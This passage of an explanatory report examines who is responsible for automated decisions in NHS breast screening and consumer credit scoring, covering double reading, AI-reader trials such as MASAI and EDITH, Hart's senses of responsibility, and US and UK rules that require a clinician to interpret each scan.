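# Who is responsible for automated decisions in medical imaging and consumer credit

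## How a mammogram and a loan application are decided, and what being responsible means

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely shapes, from data about that person. Such decisions have become common in medical imaging and consumer credit. In breast screening, software scores mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer, and researchers have tested it as a replacement for one of the two people who normally read each image. In consumer lending, software turns an applicant's financial history into a score, and many lenders refuse applicants with low scores within seconds. Rules in both fields assign responsibility for the result to a person, such as a clinician, an employee who reviews a refusal, or an officer who answers for the whole system, but sometimes only to an institution.

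Who is responsible for a wrong result depends on who normally does what, and on which of several meanings of "responsible" is intended.

### A mammogram, from the X-ray room to the letter

The mammogram followed here is an English one, because the National Health Service (NHS) publishes its procedure in unusual detail, down to who sorts the finished cases. Practice differs elsewhere. Double reading, in which two readers judge the same mammogram, is standard in many countries but uncommon in the United States, according to Ridley (2020), in *Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?*

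The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. The mammographer is either a registered radiographer or an assistant working under one. *Guidance for breast screening mammographers* (2025) notes that this is the only health professional most women meet. The people who decide on the result therefore usually never see the woman. The mammographer checks her identity on three points, such as name, date of birth and address, takes two views of each breast, and records any symptom. If only the mammographer has noticed a sign, the mammographer records it on the computer but does not tell the woman, because nobody has confirmed it yet. Each image carries the mammographer's identification. At Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust (2024), the mammographer also signs a form to confirm the woman's identity, her consent, the justification for the examination and the completeness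 of the digital records.

The case then waits in the National Breast Screening System (NBSS), the database that records each woman's screening from invitation to outcome, until a first reader opens it. Readers may be doctors or radiographers with advanced training. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) allows both readers of a case to be advanced radiographic practitioners, with no radiologist involved. Each reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year, or about a hundred in a working week. The reader checks that the paperwork, the database and the image workstation all show the same woman, decides what any recorded symptom means, and immediately enters a finding. A reader who wants further tests must also enter a reason.

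A second reader has to judge the same images. Services can set NBSS to hide the first opinion ("blind reading"), but they don't have to, and even then the second reader may see it on the paper forms that travel with the case. The independence of the two readings therefore varies between services, and so does the value of having a second name on the record. The second reading is useful, because one reader catches and the other misses about 10% of detected cancers, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*.

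If both readers find the images normal, the woman goes back to the three-year screening cycle. If both find something abnormal, the service normally recalls her for further tests. (NHS documents also use "routine recall" for the ordinary invitation three years later.) If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a panel. A third reader who arbitrates alone must work at consultant level and have written approval from the head of the screening service.

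Some services also arbitrate when both readers report an abnormality, to lower a high recall rate. According to the image-reading guidance, arbitration can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot increase sensitivity, the share of cancers found. This is because a case that both readers pass as normal doesn't usually reach an arbitrator.

Few cases reach arbitration. Ridley reports that of 40,588 examinations Nisha Sharma's team in Leeds collected from three screening centres, 1,216 (3%) needed it. The centres recalled 4% of the women. The NHS's *Breast screening info FAQs and telephone script* gives the same recall figure and adds that one in four women called back has cancer.

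*Breast screening: screening office management* (2025) requires each NBSS account to belong to one person and prohibits sharing. The system logs the user name against each change. In exceptional circumstances, a "superuser" may correct a result that an absent reader entered, but only under the superuser's own login.

The second reader, or whoever arbitrated, sorts the cases by outcome, and the screening office sends the letters. The woman should receive hers within two weeks of the appointment. A simplified NHS England template for a normal result (2017) ends with a blank for a doctor's name, as does the matching letter for unclear pictures. Nothing in either template connects that doctor to the reading, so the letter may well come from a doctor who never looked at her images. The names of the two people who did look are kept in a database.

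A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic for more imaging, an examination and perhaps a needle biopsy. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (January 2026 version) calls the person in charge of her case there the "responsible assessor". Before signing off the case, the assessor must be satisfied that the team has done every appropriate test. If nobody took a biopsy, a second responsible assessor should review the case before sign-off. The names of the decision makers go into NBSS.

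### A loan application, from the form to the refusal

An online loan application involves far fewer people than a mammogram. The applicant enters her income, job and housing costs, and the sum she wants. The lender can then use only its own data or buy information from a credit agency, which gathers consumers' financial records from many sources. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes both options. France and Belgium have no such agencies, while in Germany a private company, SCHUFA, plays a central part.

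The agency's software turns the record into a credit score, a number that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. SCHUFA produces its scores automatically, so no analyst signs them. The score carries only a company's name, which is SCHUFA in Germany and often FICO in the United States, where FICO's scores cover most Americans.

The lender then applies its own rules, which its staff wrote before this applicant appeared. The rules might cap the loan at some multiple of income, and they often include a cut-off score. According to Genicot, many lenders treat the score as one factor among several but automatically refuse anyone below the cut-off. An applicant below it is therefore refused on the score alone, however good the rest of her form looks. A lender may approve an applicant above the cut-off at once or, if it keeps a middle band for doubtful cases, have an employee (an underwriter)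 review the file and record a decision.

An approval leads to a contract between the applicant and the lender, and a refusal leads to a message from the lender as an institution. In the United States, this message is the adverse action notice, which gives the outcome and either the main reasons for it or how to obtain them. Someone at the lender chose the cut-off, and the company could probably name that person, but he or she did not decide this applicant's case.

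A German case shows how little an applicant may learn after being refused a loan. A lender turned a woman down because of her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld further detail, citing business confidentiality. The lender could not have explained the score either, since it had not calculated it. With so little information, she could hardly have found out whether the refusal was mistaken, though the dispute was not about that question. Her lawsuit led the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule in December 2023 that such a score can itself count as a decision.

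### Four things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always held the winter storms responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane. The courts found him responsible in both criminal and civil proceedings.

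Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity is the mental ability to understand and control what one does. It is seldom disputed in the case of a radiologist or a bank manager, but the other three senses need more care.

A person can cause an outcome without being at fault. In one of Johnson's examples, a driver has a heart attack, misses a stop sign and causes a crash, but nobody would blame her. Things and events, such as the captain's storms, can also be causes, so software can be responsible in this causal sense whether or not it has a mind.

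Holding the task is what Hart called role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with being a captain, a mammogram reader or a lender. These duties exist before anything goes wrong.

Liability is the legal duty to pay damages or bear a penalty for harm or a breach. It often falls on whoever caused the harm and was at fault, but not always. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

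That leaves answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. Hart does not list it separately, and in Johnson's summary, liability sometimes involves giving an account of what happened. Later philosophers separated the two. Duff (2007) starts from this distinction in *Answering for Crime*. A person is answerable *to* somebody who has the standing to call her to account, and whether she must also suffer a penalty is a further question. Leverick (2009) explains in a review of the book that Duff puts the question of who must answer, for what and to whom, logically first. Someone who pleads self-defence accepts that she must answer for the blow, but argues that other facts should block her liability. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) also separates strict liability from strict answerability. Roughly, a rule can oblige someone to give an account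 whenever a certain thing happens, yet not hold her liable if the account is good.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, goes further and holds that the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to account for oneself by giving reasons, whether as a justification or as an excuse. He thinks Hart tied the subject too closely to blame. For Gardner, even a bad reason counts as an answer, but something that merely caused the person to act does not.

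Gardner's idea applies uncomfortably well to lending software, though he was not writing about it. A mammogram reader who is asked why she judged an image normal can point to what it shows. If a call-centre employee is asked why the bank refused a loan, she can explain why she passed on the message (the screen showed a refusal), but she can't give reasons for the score because she did not assess the application.

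A duty to explain seems to be more than good manners, even with no penalty behind it. A patient may badly want to know whether her cancer was visible three years ago, even if nobody owes her money, and a refused applicant who learns the reason can correct an error before she applies again.

### One missed cancer and one wrongful refusal

Suppose both readers pass a woman's mammogram as normal, and a year later she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. A cancer found between two screening rounds is called an interval cancer. Her mammogram may have shown nothing, or it may have shown something that both readers missed. If they missed something, they helped cause the delay in diagnosis, and judging the images was their job. Whether they were at fault is a separate question, since some interval cancers are inevitable in any screening programme, as *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic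 practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2024) acknowledges.

The explanation, though, need not come from either reader. *Process for disclosing results in breast screening* (2020) gives an example procedure in which the clinic that diagnosed the cancer informs the screening service, which reviews the old images, classifies the case and reports back. The patient is then offered the chance to hear the findings. This looks much like strict answerability, because the review happens whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. If the reading was negligent, a claim for damages in England is normally against the NHS trust, the public body that runs the hospital, rather than against the reader. So the readers are responsible for the task and may be part of the cause, while the service answers for the result and the trust pays any damages.

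Things can also go wrong between the X-ray room and the reading room. *The importance of screening and recall for breast cancer* (2022), from the law firm Shoosmiths, describes a client with a newly indented nipple. The radiographer told her that, given what was on the form, she would probably need further screening. The letter that followed reported no findings and promised a routine mammogram in three years. The firm acted for the woman, so its account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the radiographer recorded the symptom and the failure came later. The assessment guidance gives ultimate responsibility for recalling a woman with symptoms to the image readers, whom this client never met.

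The example of a wrongful refusal here is invented. Suppose a telephone company reports a stranger's unpaid bill under an applicant's name. The credit agency's software lowers her score, she falls below the lender's cut-off, and the lender's system refuses her. The telephone company's mistake caused the refusal, as did the cut-off, in a weaker sense. Deciding on the loan was the lender's task. If she asks why she was refused, the lender can tell her that her score was too low, but only the agency can explain why it was low, and the agency will object that it does not decide on loans. The agency or the telephone company might be liable for handling false data, or nobody might be, if she cannot prove a loss.

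Two people looked at the mammogram images and could say what they saw, but nobody looked at the loan applicant. In the loan case, the mistake, the decision and the explanation each came from a different company.

### Where the rules put a named human

Rules can put a named person at three points.

Case-by-case sign-off requires a named person to judge each case before the decision takes effect. At the clinic, the responsible assessor does this for each woman, and in double reading, two named readers do it for each mammogram. The workload grows with the number of cases. A signature also can't show how carefully the person looked. This matters once software supplies an opinion, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

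Under review on request, a human looks at an automated decision only if the affected person asks. This costs far less than reviewing every decision, since most people never ask, but it works only if the applicant knows that a machine decided and suspects a mistake. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, takes this approach for many decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are made without meaningful human involvement.

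A responsible officer answers for a system as a whole, not for single decisions. In English breast screening, this officer is the director of breast screening. Under *Breast screening: best practice guidance on leading a breast screening service* (2018), the director has overall accountability for the local service, from identifying the women to invite up to the point of diagnosis, and is responsible to the chief executive of the trust. The director must also make sure that NBSS records the right individuals' names against the work in each case. The director cannot re-read the mammograms, because the trust need only set aside one working session for the role, normally about four hours a week, and more in large services. The director influences single results through audits, training and the yearly review of each reader's figures.

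A field can use more than one of these arrangements at once.

| Where the named human stands | Breast screening in England | Consumer lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on each case | Two readers for every mammogram; a responsible assessor for every woman at the assessment clinic | Nobody in a fully automated application; an underwriter if the lender refers the case to one |
| Review on request | No direct counterpart, since humans read every image; after a later cancer diagnosis the patient can ask for the findings of the image review | An employee reconsiders an automated refusal if the applicant asks, where the law grants that right |
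| Responsible officer | The director of breast screening | A senior manager who answers for an area of the business, where regulators demand one, as in the United Kingdom |

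## AI as one of two readers of a mammogram, and who decides on recall

European screening services have begun using AI to help read mammograms, but people still decide which women to recall. AI has changed how many people look at a woman's images and what happens when one of them disagrees with the software. Services use or test AI in four ways, sometimes in combination.

AI can replace one of the two readers, so that a person and the software each judge the mammogram. If the two disagree, human arbitrators make the final decision. If both find the images normal, the woman gets the all-clear after only one person has judged them.

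Under AI triage, software scores each mammogram before anyone reads it. One radiologist reads each low-scoring mammogram, and two read each of the others. The radiologists make the final decision on recall.

AI can also mark suspicious areas on the image for the human readers, who may follow or ignore the marks. If two people still read every mammogram, the marks do not formally change who decides on recall.

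AI can also act as an extra check after two people have read the mammogram. The software picks out some cases for a person to review again, so a human still makes the final decision. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes one such service, in which the software flagged 1,186 of 15,953 cases (7.4%) in live use. The share had been above 10% in the pilots, and a stricter threshold reduced it to a level the site's staff could handle. Over the whole period, the extra step found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. Because it adds to the staff's work, it is a poor answer to a shortage of radiologists.

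### Replacing one radiologist in Stockholm

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm had that shortage. Its programme invites about 80,000 women a year. Karin Dembrower, a radiologist there, said in a talk covered by Healthcare in Europe that the hospital wanted to know whether AI could take over one of the two readings. The resulting trial, ScreenTrustCAD, ran from April 2021 to June 2022 with 55,581 women aged 40 to 74.

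Two radiologists and a commercial AI system assessed every mammogram. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, this let the researchers compare several combinations of readers on the same women. The radiologists did not see the AI result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a case went to a consensus discussion if the software's score passed a set threshold, even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

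The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, AI alone found 246, and both radiologists plus AI found 269. Even when AI was the only reader, radiologists decided on recall, because the software could only send a case to them for discussion.

Adding AI to the two radiologists raised the number of cancers found from 250 to 269. Removing the second radiologist then lowered it to 261. Replacing the second radiologist with AI therefore found 11 more cancers overall, but eight women whose cancer only the second radiologist had flagged would have received an all-clear. These figures exclude cancers that all three readers missed.

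The hospital has since put AI into routine use in place of one radiologist. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the risks of this change. To explain the trial's result, Dembrower told Capio S:t Göran's news page that radiologists tend to agree with one another because they see the same things, and that AI complements them because they can't know what they overlook. If she is right, a record with two radiologists' names on it reflects less independent checking than one might suppose.

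### Triage in the Capital Region of Denmark

Danish authorities considered using AI across whole regions. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the Danish Health Authority has recommended that AI replace the first reader in double reading, if it proves efficient. Second readers in Denmark tend to be more experienced than first readers, so the programme would usually keep the more experienced reader's opinion.

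The Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, started using AI in breast cancer screening on 18 November 2021. Vejborg (2026), who heads the region's screening programme, describes the workflow in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*. A system called Transpara scores the mammogram at the end of the examination. If the score is low, the region counts AI as the first reader and one breast radiologist as the second. If the radiologist sees something suspicious, the two readers disagree, and the case goes on a list for consensus. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms with the AI's assistance, without knowing each other's opinion.

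The region requires a radiologist to make every decision. A woman with a low AI score isn't cleared until a radiologist has read her images, and a high score alone isn't enough to recall her. The programme had simulated giving AI more authority, using 114,421 past screenings. In one simulation, AI alone cleared the women at lowest risk and directly recalled those at highest risk. In another, AI replaced the radiologists altogether, with a threshold that matched their sensitivity, and false positives (recalls of women without cancer) rose from 2,107 to 5,825. Such recalls are frightening and take a lot of work. Vejborg estimates that one assessment takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings.

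*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm et al., 2024) compared 60,751 women screened before the region began using AI with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of women, up from 0.70%, and the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. Of the women recalled, 33.6% had cancer, up from 22.6%.

The software may not explain all of the improvement. Women in the AI period had gone longer since their last mammogram (a median of 993 days, compared with 845), which gives a tumour more time to grow large enough to see. The recall rate just before the AI period was also unusually high. Vejborg gives 2.5% for the previous screening round, almost the same as the rate with AI, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The study also couldn't count interval cancers, so it can't establish whether readers missed more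 or fewer tumours than before.

The low-risk group gives some idea of what the remaining radiologist contributes. Up to the end of 2022, the AI assigned 53,438 screenings to this group. The programme recalled 215 of these women, and 14 had cancer. In all 14, the lesion was new or had changed since the previous mammogram. Unlike the radiologists, Transpara did not compare the images with earlier ones. Without a human reader, these women would not have been recalled, because their scores were low. Only one radiologist read each of these screenings, and a second might have found more cancers.

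### The Swedish trial that counted later cancers

The MASAI trial in Sweden supplied the figure that the Danish comparison lacked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. The software was again Transpara, which scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

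Earlier results, summarised in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading for radiologists in the AI-supported group. But a higher detection rate is hard to interpret by itself, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of whether the missing second reader matters, because if single reading missed dangerous tumours, more of them should appear in the following two years.

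Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its standard for non-inferiority, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

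This is the best evidence so far that a programme can use one radiologist instead of two for most women without missing more cancers. It covers triage and AI marks together, so it doesn't show whether triage would work as well without the marks. It also comes from a country that screens most women every 18 months to two years. England screens every three years, which gives a missed tumour longer to grow before the next mammogram.

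Although the average results were good, screening still missed cancers in some women in the AI group. For many of these women, only one radiologist had read the mammogram.

### When human arbitrators overrule the software

In the Danish and Swedish programmes, the software's output is mainly used to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. If it were a full second reader in the NHS, its readings would also often differ from the first reader's, and arbitrators would have to choose between them. Two studies in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 examined this arrangement using a system that Google developed. Google employees were among the researchers on both studies, and a British public research body funded the research.

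In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran AI software on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. It identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer that emerged over 39 months of follow-up, including those that nobody could have been expected to see on the original images. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI raised cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration at services that arbitrate all recalls, and by slightly more at the others.

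AI's gain as a second reader mostly disappeared once people arbitrated. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They identified which cases would need arbitration with the two original human readers, and which would need it with the first reader and AI. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. The mammograms were old, so the decisions did not affect the women's care. After arbitration, the pathway with AI found 49.2% of cancers and the human one 48.0%, a difference well within chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two human readers.

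Arbitration removed most of the gain from using AI on future interval cancers, which are the hardest to see. Before arbitration, either the first reader or AI had flagged 32.4% of these cancers, about twice the 15.4% that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it.

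Humans overruled the software on 2,307 of the 3,124 occasions when it recommended recalling a woman without cancer. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer, so they removed about 25 false alarms for every cancer missed. The software's correct recalls were sometimes correct by luck. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the software had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who found normal tissue in the marked area had judged that area correctly, although the woman had a cancer somewhere else. In another 24 women the software had marked only the cancer, and these look more like real missed chances to detect it.

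Xi and Golden (2026), who work on the system at Google, conclude in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that researchers need to build experts' trust and make the AI's results easier to explain. Making the results easier to explain seems more urgent. The arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas, without a score or a reason. Kelly and colleagues point out that the software does not currently provide the reason that the NHS database requires for each recall. If it became a second reader now, someone would presumably have to supply the reason for a recall they had not suggested.

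Using AI as the second reader would also leave arbitrators with a larger share of the remaining work, and some services don't let radiographers arbitrate. Arbitration rose from 3.9% of cases to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that readers would still save 36% and 44% of their time at the two centres, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On the same assumption, the study's counts give a saving closer to a third at both centres. Kelly and colleagues estimate a 32% saving for their five services.

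Whoever sets the threshold at which the software proposes a recall affects thousands of women without reading their mammograms. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently alongside live screening at two services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had set the thresholds using images several years old, and the X-ray machines and the readers' habits had changed since. A stricter threshold lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

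### What the British and German programmes promise

The NHS programme still requires two human readers, according to Kelly and colleagues. Any departure therefore needs special approval, and the largest is a trial called EDITH. The trial team plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The team randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arrangements: ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI triage. In the triage group, one expert reads the images if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two read them if it is high. Disagreements and all cases with a very high AI score go to human arbitration.

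Women learn about the EDITH trial from a link in their invitation letter. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises that a human expert will look at all images, with "final decisions about cancer detection made by at least two human experts".

The first half of the promise is clear, but the second half is harder to reconcile with the design. Suppose the AI rates a mammogram as low-likelihood, one expert checks it and finds nothing, and the woman gets a normal result. Because the AI and the expert agree, the case does not go to arbitration, and only one human has judged it. The promise makes sense if "decisions about cancer detection" means only decisions to recall. But an all-clear is also a decision, and it is the one that matters to a woman whose cancer was missed.

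The sheet also describes the change to the second reader in softer terms than the registration does. The registration describes one AI group as "replacing the second reader with AI". The sheet says AI in this group will look for cancers that the expert might have missed, which could sound like an addition to the usual two experts, though it states elsewhere that women in the AI groups will have at least one expert. A woman who objects can opt out before or at her appointment, and two experts will then read her images without AI. Women with breast implants also keep two human readers, because the software can't process their mammograms.

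The team will share the results with the government and the screening services, which can then decide whether to adopt AI nationally. Until then, using a single human reader remains an exception to the NHS rule.

Germany's screening programme still requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Software can assist them or act as a third reader, but it can't replace either of them. This keeps two radiologists answerable for each woman's reading, but the programme gives up the largest saving that AI offers.

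### How many women have only one reader

Ordinary double reading of 1,000 women's mammograms takes 2,000 human readings, not counting arbitration. If AI sends 70% of the women to a single radiologist, those 700 women need 700 readings and the other 300 need 600, for a total of 1,300, or 35% fewer. The percentage of readings saved is always half the percentage of women whose mammograms are read by one radiologist instead of two, because each of those women needs half as many readings.

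The Danish results fit this rule. Lauritzen and colleagues report that the Capital Region saved 38,977 of 116,492 readings, or 33.5%. Each saved reading belonged to a different woman, so 66.9% of the women had one human reader instead of two. Both percentages describe the same change, but the second is more useful to anyone asking who looked at her mammogram.

In the Swedish trial, the 44% reduction in readings implies that nearly nine in ten women had only one human reader. In the London study, AI replaced the second reader for everyone whose images it could process, and the remaining 8.7% still had two human readers.

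| Arrangement | Human readings per 1,000 women, before arbitration | Women with only one human reader at that stage | Who decides on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 2,000 | None | The two readers, or human arbitrators if they disagree |
| AI triage, Capital Region of Denmark | 1,331 | 669 | Radiologists |
| AI triage, MASAI trial | About 1,100 | Nearly 900 | Radiologists |
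| AI replaces the second reader, London study | 1,087 | 913 | Human arbitrators if the reader and AI disagree; at one of the two centres, for every proposed recall |
| AI as an extra check after double reading | 2,000, plus about 74 reviews | None | Human readers and reviewers |

A small increase in recalls would cancel the Danish reduction of 669 readings per 1,000 women. Vejborg estimates that one assessment is equivalent to 30 to 50 readings, so 13 to 22 additional recalls per 1,000 women would be enough. The region therefore has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to keep radiologists in charge of recall.

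### One radiologist where there used to be two

Radiologists are less sure what being in charge now means. Dorthe Brogård Kristensen, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, interviewed Danish radiologists and chief physicians, including some in regions that were about to introduce AI. Most were optimistic that it would save time and improve quality. But Kristensen's *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?* also describes a worry that AI may leave one person with the responsibility two readers used to share. She asks whether the radiologist alone is responsible if both the radiologist and the software miss a cancer.

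She also sees the radiologist's job changing from one of two decision-makers to a supervisor who checks the software's work. There are no general guidelines for this checking, and radiologists have no training in it. The software can mistakenly flag scars, implants, calcifications and blood vessels as suspicious, and the radiologist has to recognise these errors, often with the help of earlier images. Some of the people she spoke to were describing what they expected to happen, so their fears are weaker evidence than experience would be.

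Her colleague Perle Møhl, an anthropologist, spent five months observing radiologists in a Danish service that had recently introduced AI. In the University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists*, she describes radiologists who already felt strongly responsible for the women whose images they read. One of them, whom she calls Hanne, had more than 25 years' experience and also examined some of the women she had recalled. Hanne could still picture the suspicious mammograms when she met the patients weeks later, and she attributed this to her sense of responsibility.

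The software did not save these radiologists much thinking. A few told Møhl that they ignored its marks, and she saw them skip the screen that showed the marks most clearly. Others, including some of the most experienced, found the marks distracting. They spent extra time working out what the software had detected and comparing its assessment with their own. A count of readings does not include this extra time.

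*Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, found that they attributed somewhat more responsibility to the radiologist when AI supports the reading and disagreed about who would be liable for a mistake. Relatively few people answered, and those with firm opinions may have been more likely to respond. *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, a case study of breast screening, found that the Danish clinicians it studied regarded even autonomous AI as ethically acceptable, while the theoretical literature did not.

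A radiologist reading alone has the same formal duty as one reading in a pair, which is to judge the images as carefully as if nobody else would. But a radiologist in a pair could count on a colleague who might notice what she overlooked and could later explain that second judgement. A low AI score offers the single reader some reassurance, since cancer is rare among women with low scores (14 cases in 53,438 screenings in Copenhagen). It may also make it harder for her to stay alert, because she has to search thousands of mammograms that the software has rated as probably normal for the few in which it is wrong.

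In the service Møhl studied, only senior radiologists read alone the mammograms that the AI has rated as low risk. Trainees spend their first years reading those rated as medium or high risk, with an experienced radiologist as the other reader. Some of the senior radiologists worry about this because they learned their own skill on thousands of normal images. The trainees will eventually have to read low-risk mammograms alone, after seeing far fewer normal images.

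## Whether a scan may be reported without a clinician

In every programme described so far, at least one person looks at each mammogram. Removing that person from the low-risk cases would save much more work, and some researchers and hospital managers want to try it. The main obstacle is that the law requires a clinician's involvement in each examination. American law requires a physician's name on the report of every mammogram. British law requires a recorded evaluation of every exposure to medical radiation, and European Union law makes a health professional responsible for every such exposure. None of these laws specifies how closely the clinician must look.

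### The physician's name on an American report

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that authorises medical devices, also sets standards for mammography clinics. Its regulation *Quality standards*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code, requires clinics to write a report of each examination that includes "the name of the interpreting physician who interpreted the mammogram". Elsewhere, the eCFR defines this person as "a licensed physician who interprets mammograms" and who meets the regulation's training requirements.

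These requirements exclude software indirectly. An interpreting physician needs a state medical licence, at least 60 hours of education in mammography and, normally, 240 supervised readings in the six months before working independently. No program can hold a medical licence, so a clinic that relied on software alone would have no interpreting physician to name in the report. Once qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years, an average of 480 a year, which is about a tenth of what the NHS requires of its readers.

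The wording leaves the physician much freedom. One reader is enough, the definition does not specify what interpreting involves, and the regulation does not require the physician to form an opinion before seeing the software's. A physician who glances at an image that software has rated normal and then signs the report may well have complied.

The clinic must also send the patient a plain-language summary, which must name the clinic but need not name the physician. The physician's name is in the full report, which goes to the patient's own doctor, or to the patient if she has not named one. She can also request a copy, which the clinic must release within 15 days. An American patient who knows to ask can therefore find out fairly easily who read her mammogram.

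The regulation requires every device a clinic uses in mammography to have the applicable FDA authorisation, and it separately requires a physician to interpret the images. Even if the FDA authorised software to read mammograms on its own, a physician would still have to interpret them until the regulation changed. The regulation covers only mammography. For a chest X-ray in the United States, the requirement for a physician comes from state licensing laws, hospital rules and insurers' payment conditions.

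### A recorded evaluation in Britain

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, known as IR(ME)R, divide the work of a scan among several people. A referrer requests it, a practitioner decides whether it is justified, and operators carry out the practical parts. The employer, usually an NHS trust, must have a written procedure for "the carrying out and recording of an evaluation for each exposure". University Hospitals Birmingham's *IR(ME)R Procedure 10* (2023) repeats this wording. Since 2024, the regulations have defined clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". This definition applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland had not adopted the 2024 amendments when the Royal College of Radiologists published *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging*.

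The person who evaluates the scan need not be a doctor. The British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical Evaluation* (2025) includes assessments by radiographers and other trained staff as well as radiologists. A British hospital can therefore report a scan without a radiologist, and English breast screening does so whenever two radiographers read a mammogram.

Official guidance does not allow software to evaluate an image on its own, though the quoted words do not mention a human. A hospital might otherwise argue that software which interprets an image and files the result has carried out and recorded an evaluation. Under *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, interpretation software counts as equipment that assists trained operators. Hospitals may use it to support clinical evaluation, but it "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising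 Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation. Guidance does not bind a court as legislation does, but a trust that departed from it would be taking a risk, because the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, enforces IR(ME)R.

Software can still do much of the work before the evaluation. The procedure at Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust distinguishes producing a report, such as a quantitative result, from evaluating the scan, and makes the person who records the evaluation responsible for it. Under this approach, the evaluator considers a software score, which becomes part of an evaluation only when a person records that evaluation.

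IR(ME)R requires only one evaluation. The NHS requirement for two human readers comes from the screening programme, which can waive it for a trial such as EDITH. The programme could not waive the remaining reader, because that reader provides the evaluation IR(ME)R requires.

### Clinical responsibility in the European Union

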